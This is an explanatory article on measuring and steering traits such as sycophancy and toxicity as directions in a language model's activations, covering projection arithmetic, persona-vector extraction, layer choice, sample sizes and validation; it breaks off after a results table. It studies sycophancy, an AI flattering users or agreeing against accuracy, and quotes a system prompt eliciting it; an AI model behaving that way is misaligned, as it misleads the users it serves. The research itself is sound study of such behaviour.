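# Measuring sycophancy and toxicity as directions in a language model's activations

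## What it means for a trait to be a direction

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Between input and output, it holds only long lists of numbers. Some traits of a model's behaviour appear to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers have found candidate directions for sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user), toxicity (abusive or hateful language), honesty, refusal, formality and many other traits.

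A trait direction can be used to measure a trait or to try to change the model's behaviour. To measure the trait, one computes how far the model's internal state lies along the direction and treats the number as a score. To change the behaviour, one pushes the internal state along the direction while the model generates text. Both uses take little compute, and neither requires retraining the model. Success with one trait, model or use does not guarantee success with another.

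### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might become token 1777. A lookup table learned in training then replaces 1777 with a vector, an ordered list of numbers such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. This initial vector is much the same for every "cat". It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and does further computation on each token separately, so by the middle of the stack the vector for "cat" also reflects the text before it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

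*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from a token's vector and adding the result back, rather than replacing the vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A 300-token reply from a 30-layer model therefore involves 9,000 activations, and anyone who wants a single sycophancy score has to choose among them or average them.

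Because every layer adds to the stream, later layers can process a vector added from outside like any other. No single entry in the list is special, because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole space and the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. So there is little reason to expect any single entry to represent sycophancy. If sycophancy has a simple representation, it is more likely to be a direction, which is a fixed mixture of all the entries.

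### Projection and cosine similarity

The arithmetic is school geometry, and two numbers per activation are enough to show it. Suppose the trait direction is b = (3, 4) and the activation is a = (4, 3). Their dot product comes from multiplying matching entries and adding: 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The length of b, written ‖b‖, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing b by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. The projection of a onto b is the dot product of a with that unit vector:

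projection = (a · b) / ‖b‖ = 24 / 5 = 4.8

This projection measures how far the activation extends along the trait direction, ignoring any component at right angles to it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) start from this formula when they score chatbots for sycophancy, toxicity and six other traits. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of a, which is 5 here too, giving 24 / 25 = 0.96. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for directions at right angles, to 1 for the same direction.

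| Activation | Dot product with (3, 4) | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 48 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 11) | 74 | 14.8 | 0.996 |

Doubling an activation from (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles its projection but doesn't change its cosine similarity. A projection can therefore be large just because the activation is long. Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, since length doesn't matter in that comparison, and use the projection as the trait score.

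A steering vector is a trait direction that someone adds to a model's activations during generation, after multiplying it by a number called the steering coefficient. With a steering vector of (3, 4) and a coefficient of 2, the activation (4, 3) becomes (4, 3) + 2 × (3, 4) = (10, 11). Its projection onto the trait direction rises by 10, which is the coefficient times the vector's length of 5. A coefficient therefore means very little without the length of the vector.

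Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that nothing in a model's training makes the ordinary dot product the right way to measure lengths and angles. A model's next-word probabilities depend on how its final vector for the text combines with a stored vector for each word. Stretching the space of word vectors and applying the compensating change to the text vectors leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between directions. For example, the directions (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, but doubling the first entry of each changes their cosine similarity from 0 to −0.58. Park and colleagues instead propose the causal inner product, which is defined so that concepts that can vary independently (French or English, male or female) are at right angles. Karny and colleagues use the ordinary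 dot product, which is defensible as long as readers don't take a cosine similarity of zero as proof that the model treats two traits separately.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, would justify treating a projection as a measurement. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023, and they rightly complain that it covers several different claims. The strong form, that every feature a model uses is a direction, is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that only some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that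 it wasn't one of the features they had in mind.

Lee and colleagues would tie each claim to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and set of texts. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes to its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per cent accuracy, while probes for black against white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent. Someone who tried only the black and white labels could have wrongly concluded that the model has no linear representation of the board. It is surely even easier to choose the wrong definition for sycophancy than for a board game.

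Even with model, layer, definition and texts all fixed, the hypothesis bundles together two claims:

- **Measurement:** one can read the trait from an activation's position along the direction.
- **Intervention:** one can change the trait in the model's output by adding the direction.

A direction can be good for reading a trait but not for steering it, because the trait can leave a trace in the activation that later layers don't use. Similarly, a barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't cause rain. A probe can also pick up whatever happens to accompany the trait. Park and colleagues imagine a collection in which the French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on it could learn to detect maleness too, and still predict French well on similar texts.

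Park and colleagues prove that reading and steering correspond under their causal inner product. But Lee and colleagues stress that the proof concerns the final layer, while probing and steering both tend to work best around the middle layers. Whether the two correspond in those layers is an empirical question, and the evidence is not encouraging.

The direction that best separates two outcomes may not be the best one for steering between them. The clearest case comes from a trait other than sycophancy. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one from the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer writes) and one from the user. A probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 per cent balanced accuracy, meaning accuracy averaged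 over the two outcomes. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the wording reached 80 per cent. The team then tried steering on four of the conflicts, where the unsteered model followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of its coherent responses. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four probes, each fitted to one conflict, raised it to 53 per cent. The steering test covered one model and four rather mechanical conflicts, such as structured data against plain text, but it seems unlikely that anyone could have identified the more effective direction from separation alone.

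Sycophancy shows a similar gap. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which a linear probe could separate sycophantic from other responses in the residual stream, but steering along the probe's directions failed. In that work, steering worked only through a small subset of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise found that steering through attention worked better than steering through the residual stream. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer more questions correctly. None produced a consistent change on new questions, though the evaluations were small. There are also hints of the reverse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns vectors that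 steer a model although the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, cannot decode them.

Steering can succeed on one measure and fail on another. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that adding their sycophancy vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic, as rated by GPT-4. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. The same method raised corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, from 0.57 to 0.83.

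A failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that a direction can't control a trait, since another layer or coefficient might have worked. But these results do show that we can't infer that a direction controls a trait from the fact that it measures the trait accurately.

### Scoring the traits from text

Testing a direction requires some measure of the trait that does not come from the direction itself, and in practice this means scoring text.

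*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common definition of sycophancy, excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, and makes it testable. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, answering 5 counts as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. This condition excludes ordinary arithmetic mistakes. Whether agreement and flattery share a direction is a separate question. Toxicity can't be checked against a right answer, and word lists detect it poorly. Braun gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", which contains an insult but doesn't insult anyone.

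Where no simple check exists, researchers use one of two kinds of automatic scorer. A classifier is a model trained for one labelling task. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, scored toxicity with an online classifier called the Perspective API, and Vennemeyer and colleagues trained their own classifier to detect flattery. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that rates how strongly a response shows a trait. Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate responses from 0 to 100, the usual range, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate them from 1 to 10. A judge can rate any trait that someone can describe, but the wording of the description becomes part of the trait's definition. With either kind of scorer, saying that a direction tracks toxicity always means that it tracks what that scorer counts as toxicity.

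Two statistics summarise how well a projection agrees with such scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher projection than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity, from 0 to 1, that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Multiplying every projection by ten changes neither statistic, so a direction can do well on both even if its projections have no meaningful unit.

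### Where the methods came from

In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which subtracts a model's activations on one prompt ("Hate") from those on another ("Love") and adds the difference to the model's activations during generation. *Representation Engineering*, published by the Center for AI Safety the same year, described a broader set of methods for detecting and controlling traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues released in late 2023 and published in 2024, reduces noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of using one. Chen and colleagues followed with persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is also an average over positive examples minus an average over negative ones, but the examples are whole responses that the model writes under system prompts encouraging or discouraging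 the trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with automating the procedure.

By now it takes little effort to produce a trait direction, and some number will always come out of the projection formula. Anyone who means to rely on that number has four questions to answer:

1. Does it track the trait? The projection should rise with the amount of sycophancy or toxicity in text that played no part in building the direction.
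2. Does it steer? Adding the vector should change the behaviour in the intended way, on most inputs and without wrecking the text.
3. Does it carry only that trait? Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, as Braun notes, so a toxicity direction may be partly a direction for gloom.
4. Can it stand beside another trait's score? Karny and colleagues found that raw projections differed widely in scale from trait to trait, so a 4.8 for sycophancy and a 4.8 for toxicity need not describe a model that is equally sycophantic and toxic.

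## Extracting a trait direction step by step

Researchers usually build trait directions using one of two methods. Both end by computing a difference in means, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The methods differ in what they use as examples and which tokens' activations they average.

### Reading a multiple-choice answer

The older method, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two answer options, only one of which shows the trait. Braun's example for impatience asks whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher appends the letter of the impatient option to the question to make a positive example and the other letter to make a negative one, so the two texts differ only in that letter. The model processes each text once, without generating any text, and the researcher records the activation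 at the answer letter.

Write a(p, c) for the activation at the chosen layer when the model processes question p followed by answer letter c. With c⁺ for the letter that shows the trait, c⁻ for the other letter and N questions, the direction is

v = (1/N) × Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ]

Averaging each side first and then subtracting gives the same vector, so v does not depend on which positive example is paired with which negative one. Pairing still guarantees that both sides cover the same questions. It also lets the researcher check whether the individual differences point the same way, which Braun found predicts successful steering.

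For sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues used a mixture of two existing question sets, one about language-processing research and one about politics. Building a vector took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. The weakness is that the model only processes a letter that stands for agreeing with someone, and never does anything sycophantic in the ordinary sense. Without further tests, we don't know whether the resulting direction has much to do with behavior like overpraising a user's poem.

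### Reading a whole response

The persona-vector recipe starts from behaviour instead. Karny and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in five steps for each trait:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other encouraging its opposite. It also wrote 40 questions describing situations in which the trait could show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
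2. Llama answered all 40 questions under all ten system prompts, which gave 400 responses.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The team kept a response to an encouraging prompt only if it scored above 50, and a response to a discouraging prompt only if it scored below 50.
4. For each response they kept, they averaged the activations over all its tokens, separately at every layer.
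5. They averaged these response averages within each group and subtracted the discouraged group from the encouraged one.

If h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of response x, and N⁺ and N⁻ are the numbers of responses that survive the filter on each side, then

v = (1/N⁺) × Σ h(x) over positive responses − (1/N⁻) × Σ h(x) over negative responses

Suppose, for example, that activations have only two entries. A positive response of three tokens with activations (4, 5), (6, 7) and (5, 6) has the average (5, 6). If the other positive responses also average (5, 6), and the negative ones average (2, 2), the trait direction is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Averaging within each response first gives long and short responses equal weight.

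Karny and colleagues print their prompts only for empathy. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) prints sycophancy pairs taken from the original persona-vector work. The table summarizes one of these pairs, alongside a mild toxicity pair that is only illustrative.

| Trait | Encouraging prompt | Discouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Please the user above all. Agree with their opinions, even at the cost of accuracy. | Put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. |
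| Toxicity (illustrative) | Be curt and dismissive. Treat the user's question as a silly one. | Be polite and take the user's question seriously. |

The direction depends as much on the right-hand column as on the left-hand one. The sycophancy pair contrasts flattery with honesty, so a response can score low either because it is frank or because there is nothing to flatter. Karny and colleagues likewise label the ends of their scales "sycophantic" and "honest", and "toxic" and "respectful". A blunt but harmless answer may score higher on a direction that runs from respect to toxicity than on one that runs from ordinary text to toxicity.

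Other teams vary the procedure. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, also use five prompt pairs and 40 questions, but build the vector from half of the questions and keep the other half for validation. That leaves 200 responses for extraction, as in Izawa and colleagues' version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses models that haven't been trained as assistants and so follow system prompts less reliably. It combines 20 questions with five ways of inducing the persona, samples ten responses to each combination, and keeps only those that score above 50 on both the trait and coherence. The coherence filter seems worth copying, since a model pushed into an odd persona sometimes produces incoherent text, and the activations from that text could distort the vector.

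### What to contrast

The two sides of a good contrast differ only in the trait. Braun gives an example of the free-form pairs that earlier work used: "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". These sentences differ in happiness, but also in the weather and the word "not". Averaging over hundreds of varied pairs should cancel out the weather, but it won't cancel out the "not" if every negative example has one.

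The main argument for multiple-choice pairs is that they come closest to changing a single thing. Whole responses differ in many more ways. A sycophantic reply probably differs from an honest one in length, warmth and number of exclamation marks, and all of these differences go into the average. But whole responses look like the behaviour that people want to measure, so they seem the better choice for scoring a chatbot's replies, provided that later tests check whether the direction is also picking up these other differences.

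The system prompt can also affect the direction, because it stays in the model's context while the model writes. The activations on response tokens can therefore reflect the instruction to flatter as well as the flattery itself. The judge can't correct for this because it is given only the response. One could remove the system prompt and run the finished responses through the model again, but Karny and colleagues used the activations from the original runs.

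Braun tested how much the choice of contrast matters, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. The prompts varied in three ways: whether the text already contained the answer letter, whether an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour came first, and whether five worked examples came first. Braun excluded the combination with none of these, leaving seven prompt types. For each type and dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs and tested how well it steered the model on 500 other questions.

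Different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions for the same behaviour. Cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 and were highest between prompt types that shared most of their components. Yet vectors from all seven types steered about equally well on average, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others. The types agreed much less on individual questions, and vectors built from worked examples alone tended to succeed on questions where several of the others failed. All the tests used the format in which the model chooses only an answer letter, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format.

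Braun concludes that the prompt types give alternative linear approximations to one underlying behaviour that isn't itself linear. The choice of prompt type hardly changes the average steering result, but it could matter more for measurement. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.07 are almost at right angles, so they could easily rank the same ten responses in different orders, and their similar steering performance gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

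### Which tokens to average

Some of the disagreement between Braun's prompt types comes from token position. When the text contained the answer letter, Braun recorded the activation at that letter, where the model predicts what comes next, probably a closing bracket. Otherwise Braun recorded the activation at the end of the question, where the model predicts the letter itself. Because the model is predicting different tokens at these two positions, there is no reason to expect the activations to be similar.

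For free-form text, the usual choice is to average activations over the response. *SYNC* (2026), a method for controlling several personas at once, reduces each response to one average point per layer, on the grounds that a persona is carried by the whole response rather than any single token. *EPSVec* (2026), which builds vectors for whole datasets instead of traits in order to generate synthetic text, provides some indirect evidence. On film reviews, it compares averaging over all tokens with using the last token alone. Under one privacy setting, averaging raised a measure of how closely the synthetic text resembled real text from 66.5 to 72.3, although the last token did slightly better on a second measure. Under a stricter setting, averaging did better on both measures.

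Averaging activations over a reply can hide brief outbursts of a trait, because the projection of an average equals the average of the projections. If ten tokens of fawning in a 100-token reply each project at 10 and the other 90 tokens at 0, the reply scores 1. A reply that is faintly ingratiating throughout, with every token at 1, gets the same score. Brief outbursts matter a good deal for toxicity, so it helps to check each token's projection as well.

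Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared directions extracted from three sets of activations in Llama 3.3 70B: those at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the response. Directions for the same personality trait were reasonably similar across the three. But when they steered the model's choices between statements about extraversion, the direction from the prompt average worked most reliably, while the one from the response average gave smoother changes but was less reliable. This was one trait in one forced-choice task, so it isn't enough to overturn the usual practice of averaging over the response, but it does leave that practice open to question.

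A vector can be built from one token position and used to score another. Karny and colleagues built theirs from response tokens and then projected the last token of a system prompt, because they wanted to predict a chatbot's personality before it had written anything. This assumes that the same direction represents the trait at both positions, which needs to be tested separately.

### Which layer

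A vector extracted from one layer is specific to that layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer. Teams use different criteria and end up choosing different layers.

| Model | Layer chosen | Criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | Largest steering effect | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20 | Scores best fit the intended trait level | Karny and colleagues |
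| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | Effective steering in earlier work | Izawa and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 (sycophancy) | Effective steering in earlier work | Izawa and colleagues |

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that introduced persona vectors, also studied the last two of these models in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. For both models they picked layer 25, which best separated sycophantic from honest examples. But they searched only layers 20, 23, 25 and 27, so they couldn't have picked layer 16, and they also used different examples and a different token position. The results therefore don't establish that sycophancy is easiest to read late in the model and easiest to change earlier on.

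Izawa and colleagues offer a more principled way to choose the layer. They computed a persona vector at every layer and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction drifted through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention step of layer 20, and then held steady through the final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the turn came at layer 14. The same pattern appeared for all six personas they tried, including sycophancy. A layer at or after the turn is a sensible place to start, since being off by a few layers there has little effect. But in a preliminary look at the larger Gemma 3 12B, they saw several turns instead of one, so the rule may not apply to other model designs.

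A more thorough search takes a lot of computing if the criterion is steering, because the model has to write new text for every layer and coefficient. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) puts an exhaustive sweep at around ten GPU-hours per trait. Criteria based on projections need far less computing. Chen, Feng and colleagues finished their search in under one GPU-hour per model.

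Panickssery and colleagues compared all the layers using 50 held-out questions per behaviour, then reported steering effects on the same questions. With a few dozen layers to choose from, the best one will look a bit better than it really is. This bias is probably small, because neighbouring layers gave similar results and most behaviours peaked at about the same depth. A third set of questions, used only for the final results, would have removed it.

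Karny and colleagues used a single layer for all eight of their trait scales, choosing the one with the best average fit. This keeps the traits in the same space, but that layer may not be the best one for sycophancy or toxicity.

### How many examples

Braun's thesis contains the most useful test of sample size, again on layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, 25 times at each size, built a vector from each subset, and measured its cosine similarity to the reference. For most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun used 250 pairs for the other experiments.

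These figures are slightly too high because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. Even if the pairs' differences were pure noise with no common direction, the vector from n of the 500 pairs would have an expected cosine similarity of about √(n/500) with the full-set vector, which is 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. One can correct for the overlap by assuming that each pair's difference is a shared direction plus independent noise. A 100-pair vector that just reaches 0.9 would then have a similarity of about 0.87 to the direction that unlimited data would give, and two vectors built from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a similarity of only about 0.76 to each other. So 100 pairs give a decent first estimate, but it would be unwise to read much into a difference in angle between two such vectors.

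Vectors from prompts with instructions converged much faster. When the text contained an instruction but no answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the reference for most datasets. This may be partly because the instructions evoke the behaviour more consistently, as Braun intended. Another likely reason is that if the same instruction precedes every question, its effect on the activations is the same in every pair and never averages out, so the vector can converge quickly on something other than the behaviour.

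The number of responses used to extract a persona vector overstates the variety of the evidence. Karny and colleagues' 400 responses per trait come from only five pairs of system prompts. Asking more questions would reduce the noise that comes from the questions, but a quirk shared by all five encouraging prompts would still affect the vector, even with 4,000 responses. For a fixed number of responses, it may be better to write 20 prompt pairs and ask ten questions under each.

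### Other ways to fit a direction

Subtracting averages is the simplest way to extract a trait direction from labeled activations. Karny and colleagues say they chose it for efficiency, and that a more sophisticated method might represent the traits more faithfully.

Linear discriminant analysis takes the same difference in means and corrects it for noise. If Σ is the matrix that describes how activations vary within each group, the direction is

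w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the positive and negative means. Suppose the difference in means is (3, 4) as before, and that within each group the first entry has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The corrected direction is proportional to (3/9, 4/1), or roughly (0.33, 4). It nearly ignores the first entry, because a gap of 3 means little in an entry that wobbles by that much anyway. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.85. If all entries are equally noisy and vary independently, the two methods agree.

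Logistic regression finds a direction differently, by fitting the weights that best predict each example's label. Examples near the boundary between the groups therefore influence the direction more than those far away.

Braun fitted both to the 500 positive and 500 negative activations of each dataset. On some datasets, the two groups overlapped heavily along the difference in means but hardly at all along the fitted directions. This isn't evidence that the fitted directions are better, because Braun projected the same activations used to fit them. An activation in Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,096 entries, and in a space that large some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing whether a classifier's direction is better requires activations that the classifier has not seen.

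The difference in means works well despite its simplicity, also because activations have more entries than there are examples. Linear discriminant analysis has to estimate how every entry varies with every other, which for 4,096 entries means more than eight million numbers, while the difference in means requires only two averages. Adding the difference in means with a coefficient of 1 also moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, which gives steering a natural step size that a classifier's direction lacks.

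All of these methods treat a trait as present or absent. Frising and Balcells used graded scores instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on five traits, and then recorded activations while the model answered ten unrelated questions in character. For each trait they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and fitted

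score = w · a + b + error

by least squares, taking the weights w as the trait direction. The attraction is obvious for anyone who wants a scale. The method uses the difference between a slightly agreeable character and a very agreeable one, whereas a cut at 50 treats a response rated 51 like one rated 99. One could do the same for sycophancy by regressing on the judge's ratings instead of thresholding them.

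The questionnaire scores only weakly constrain the fit. Ten items per trait on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals, while an activation in this model has 8,192 entries. Countless sets of weights would match the averaged scores perfectly, so the fitting procedure determines which set is used. However, the resulting directions later separated adjectives that suit a trait from adjectives that don't, which is good evidence that they captured something real.

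Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, can work without labels. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave directions similar to a difference in means. But Frising and Balcells found that their directions of greatest variance were nearly at right angles to the regression directions at the last token. These results are compatible because the largest source of variation depends on the examples. The trait is the largest source when the examples come in tight pairs that differ mainly in the trait, but probably not when they are 406 characters ranging from Tony Soprano to Lady Mary Crawley. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) sets up a comparison of principal component analysis and difference in means for sycophancy. It computes an average activation for each of many personas, then takes either the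 sycophantic personas' mean minus the others' mean, or the first principal component of all the personas' averages.

Chen, Feng and colleagues keep 100 or 150 principal components instead of one because they argue that sycophancy has several dimensions. They compute the components from 200 paired differences after subtracting the mean difference. The components therefore describe how the pairs vary around the mean difference, and may not include the mean difference itself, which the standard recipes use as the entire vector. The result is a region for steering, with no obvious single score.

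Another option is to train the vector, as one of the two methods in *SYNC* does. It freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the added vector until the model assigns more probability to responses that fit the persona than to responses that don't. This optimises the vector for its effect on the output, but requires a training run for each persona. The method suits steering better than measurement, because nothing in the training rewards a vector for matching the activations that occur when the model shows the trait without the added vector.

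Finally, one can take the difference in means separately at the output of each attention head, of which every layer has dozens. Izawa and colleagues did this, then scored each head by the dot product between its contribution and the vector for the layer's whole attention output. Three heads stood out in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In most of their comparisons, steering at these heads damaged the text less than steering the residual stream. However, the same three heads scored highest for sycophancy, malice, humour and every other persona they tried, so the heads seem to handle style in general, and anything specific to sycophancy must lie in the direction of the vector within them.

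### How extraction fails

The formulas return a vector for any input, so the result can include differences unrelated to the trait. In multiple-choice data, the most common of these is the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer always separate by whether the letter is A or B, which they call letter clustering. Separation by trait, which they call behavioural clustering, emerged about a third of the way through the layers. If u is the average activation for A minus that for B, and A is the trait-showing answer in a share q of the questions, the final vector contains (2q − 1) × u. This term is zero when the questions are evenly split, but 0.4u when A shows the trait in 70 per cent of them, which could easily obscure a weak trait signal.

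Shuffling the options so that each letter is right half the time removes the bias, but the letter still adds noise to every pair. Chen, Feng and colleagues remove this noise altogether. They first ask the model a question without any user opinion to learn its own answer, then choose a different option for the user to favour. One version of the prompt puts the user's option at A, and the other puts the model's own answer there. Both versions end with the answer A, so they differ in whether that answer agrees with the user.

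Extraction can also fail when the model rarely shows the trait. Karny and colleagues got their weakest vector for hallucination, and suggest that the model didn't produce it consistently enough on request. But Zeng and colleagues found that hallucination, like sycophancy, was among the traits that responded most to steering in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so the weak vector may be due more to the prompts or the model than to the trait. A trait can also appear too often. Qwen3-8B strongly showed 24 of the 53 traits in Zeng and colleagues' inventory without any steering. For traits like these, the discouraging prompts have to suppress the model's usual behavior, and there may be too few negative examples.

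If a filter keeps only 20 of 200 positive responses, the random error in their average grows about threefold. Worse, the remaining responses will tend to come from the few questions that bring the trait out, while the negative responses cover all 40 questions. The subtraction then also picks up the subject matter of those few questions. Keeping a question only when both sides have a usable response would restore the balance but shrink the sample further.

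Refusals cause the same problem for harmful traits, and the missing examples are systematic. A safety-trained model may refuse prompts that encourage the trait. If the filter misses those refusals, the "positive" average partly represents refusal. If the filter removes them, the positive set shrinks, which Karny and colleagues suspect made their vectors for safety-related traits less faithful. For one harmful trait, Zeng and colleagues got no positive examples from gpt-oss-20b (N⁺ = 0), so they had nothing to average. This sampling failure doesn't show that the model lacks an internal representation of the trait.

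When a model refuses many of the prompts for toxicity, the remaining responses still yield a vector, so the problem is easier to miss than if no responses remained. Those responses are likely to be the milder ones. A direction built from them may mostly track rudeness, and using it to score more severe toxicity is extrapolation.

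## Testing whether the projection measures the trait

A direction that mostly tracks rudeness, or even reply length, can still produce believable toxicity scores. The only way to detect this is to compare the projections with other evidence. The easiest test uses new examples of the same kind as those used to build the vector. A harder test is whether the projections match graded amounts of the trait, and an even harder one is whether they match ratings of what the model writes. The hardest is whether they keep matching those ratings when the context or the model changes.

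### Separating new examples

The basic test is to project positive and negative examples that played no part in the extraction and see how much the two sets of scores overlap. Besides AUROC, Braun measures the overlap with the discriminability index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It divides the gap between the two groups' average projections by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½ (s⁺² + s⁻²))

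Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean projections of the positive and negative examples, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. Suppose three toxic replies project at 4, 6 and 8, and three harmless ones at 1, 3 and 5. The means are 6 and 3 and both variances are 4, so d′ is 3/2 = 1.5. The toxic reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless reply (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

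When both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. Both measures are worth reporting because AUROC can't rise any further once the groups stop overlapping, while d′ keeps growing as they move apart but ignores the sign of the gap. A direction that puts every toxic reply below every harmless one could have a high d′, and only its AUROC of 0 would show the error.

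The examples need to be new because a difference in means, like a fitted classifier, tends to separate its own training examples even if the labels are random. With 250 examples on each side and 4,096 independent, equally noisy entries, pure noise would give a d′ of about √(2 × 4,096 / 250), or 5.7, on the training examples and close to 0 on new ones. The entries of real activations are far from independent, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Because Braun's d′ values come from training activations, they don't measure how well a direction would classify new text, though they are useful for comparing behaviours, which was Braun's purpose.

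New examples can also be too similar to the ones used to find the direction. If the system prompts that encourage the trait also encourage something else, such as exclamation marks, replies to new questions will show it too, and a direction that tracks only exclamation marks would get a high AUROC. Holding out some of the system prompts as well as some of the questions makes the test fairer.

### Matching the level a prompt asks for

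A sycophancy scale should distinguish sycophantic replies from honest ones, and its score should rise with the amount of sycophancy. Karny and colleagues tested the second requirement for each trait they studied. They asked Claude Haiku to write 25 three-sentence system prompts per trait, five for each level from 1 to 5, that would make an assistant express the trait at that level. They projected the activation at each prompt's final token in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct onto the trait vector, then fitted a straight line relating the requested level to the score.

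| Trait | R² between requested level and score |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

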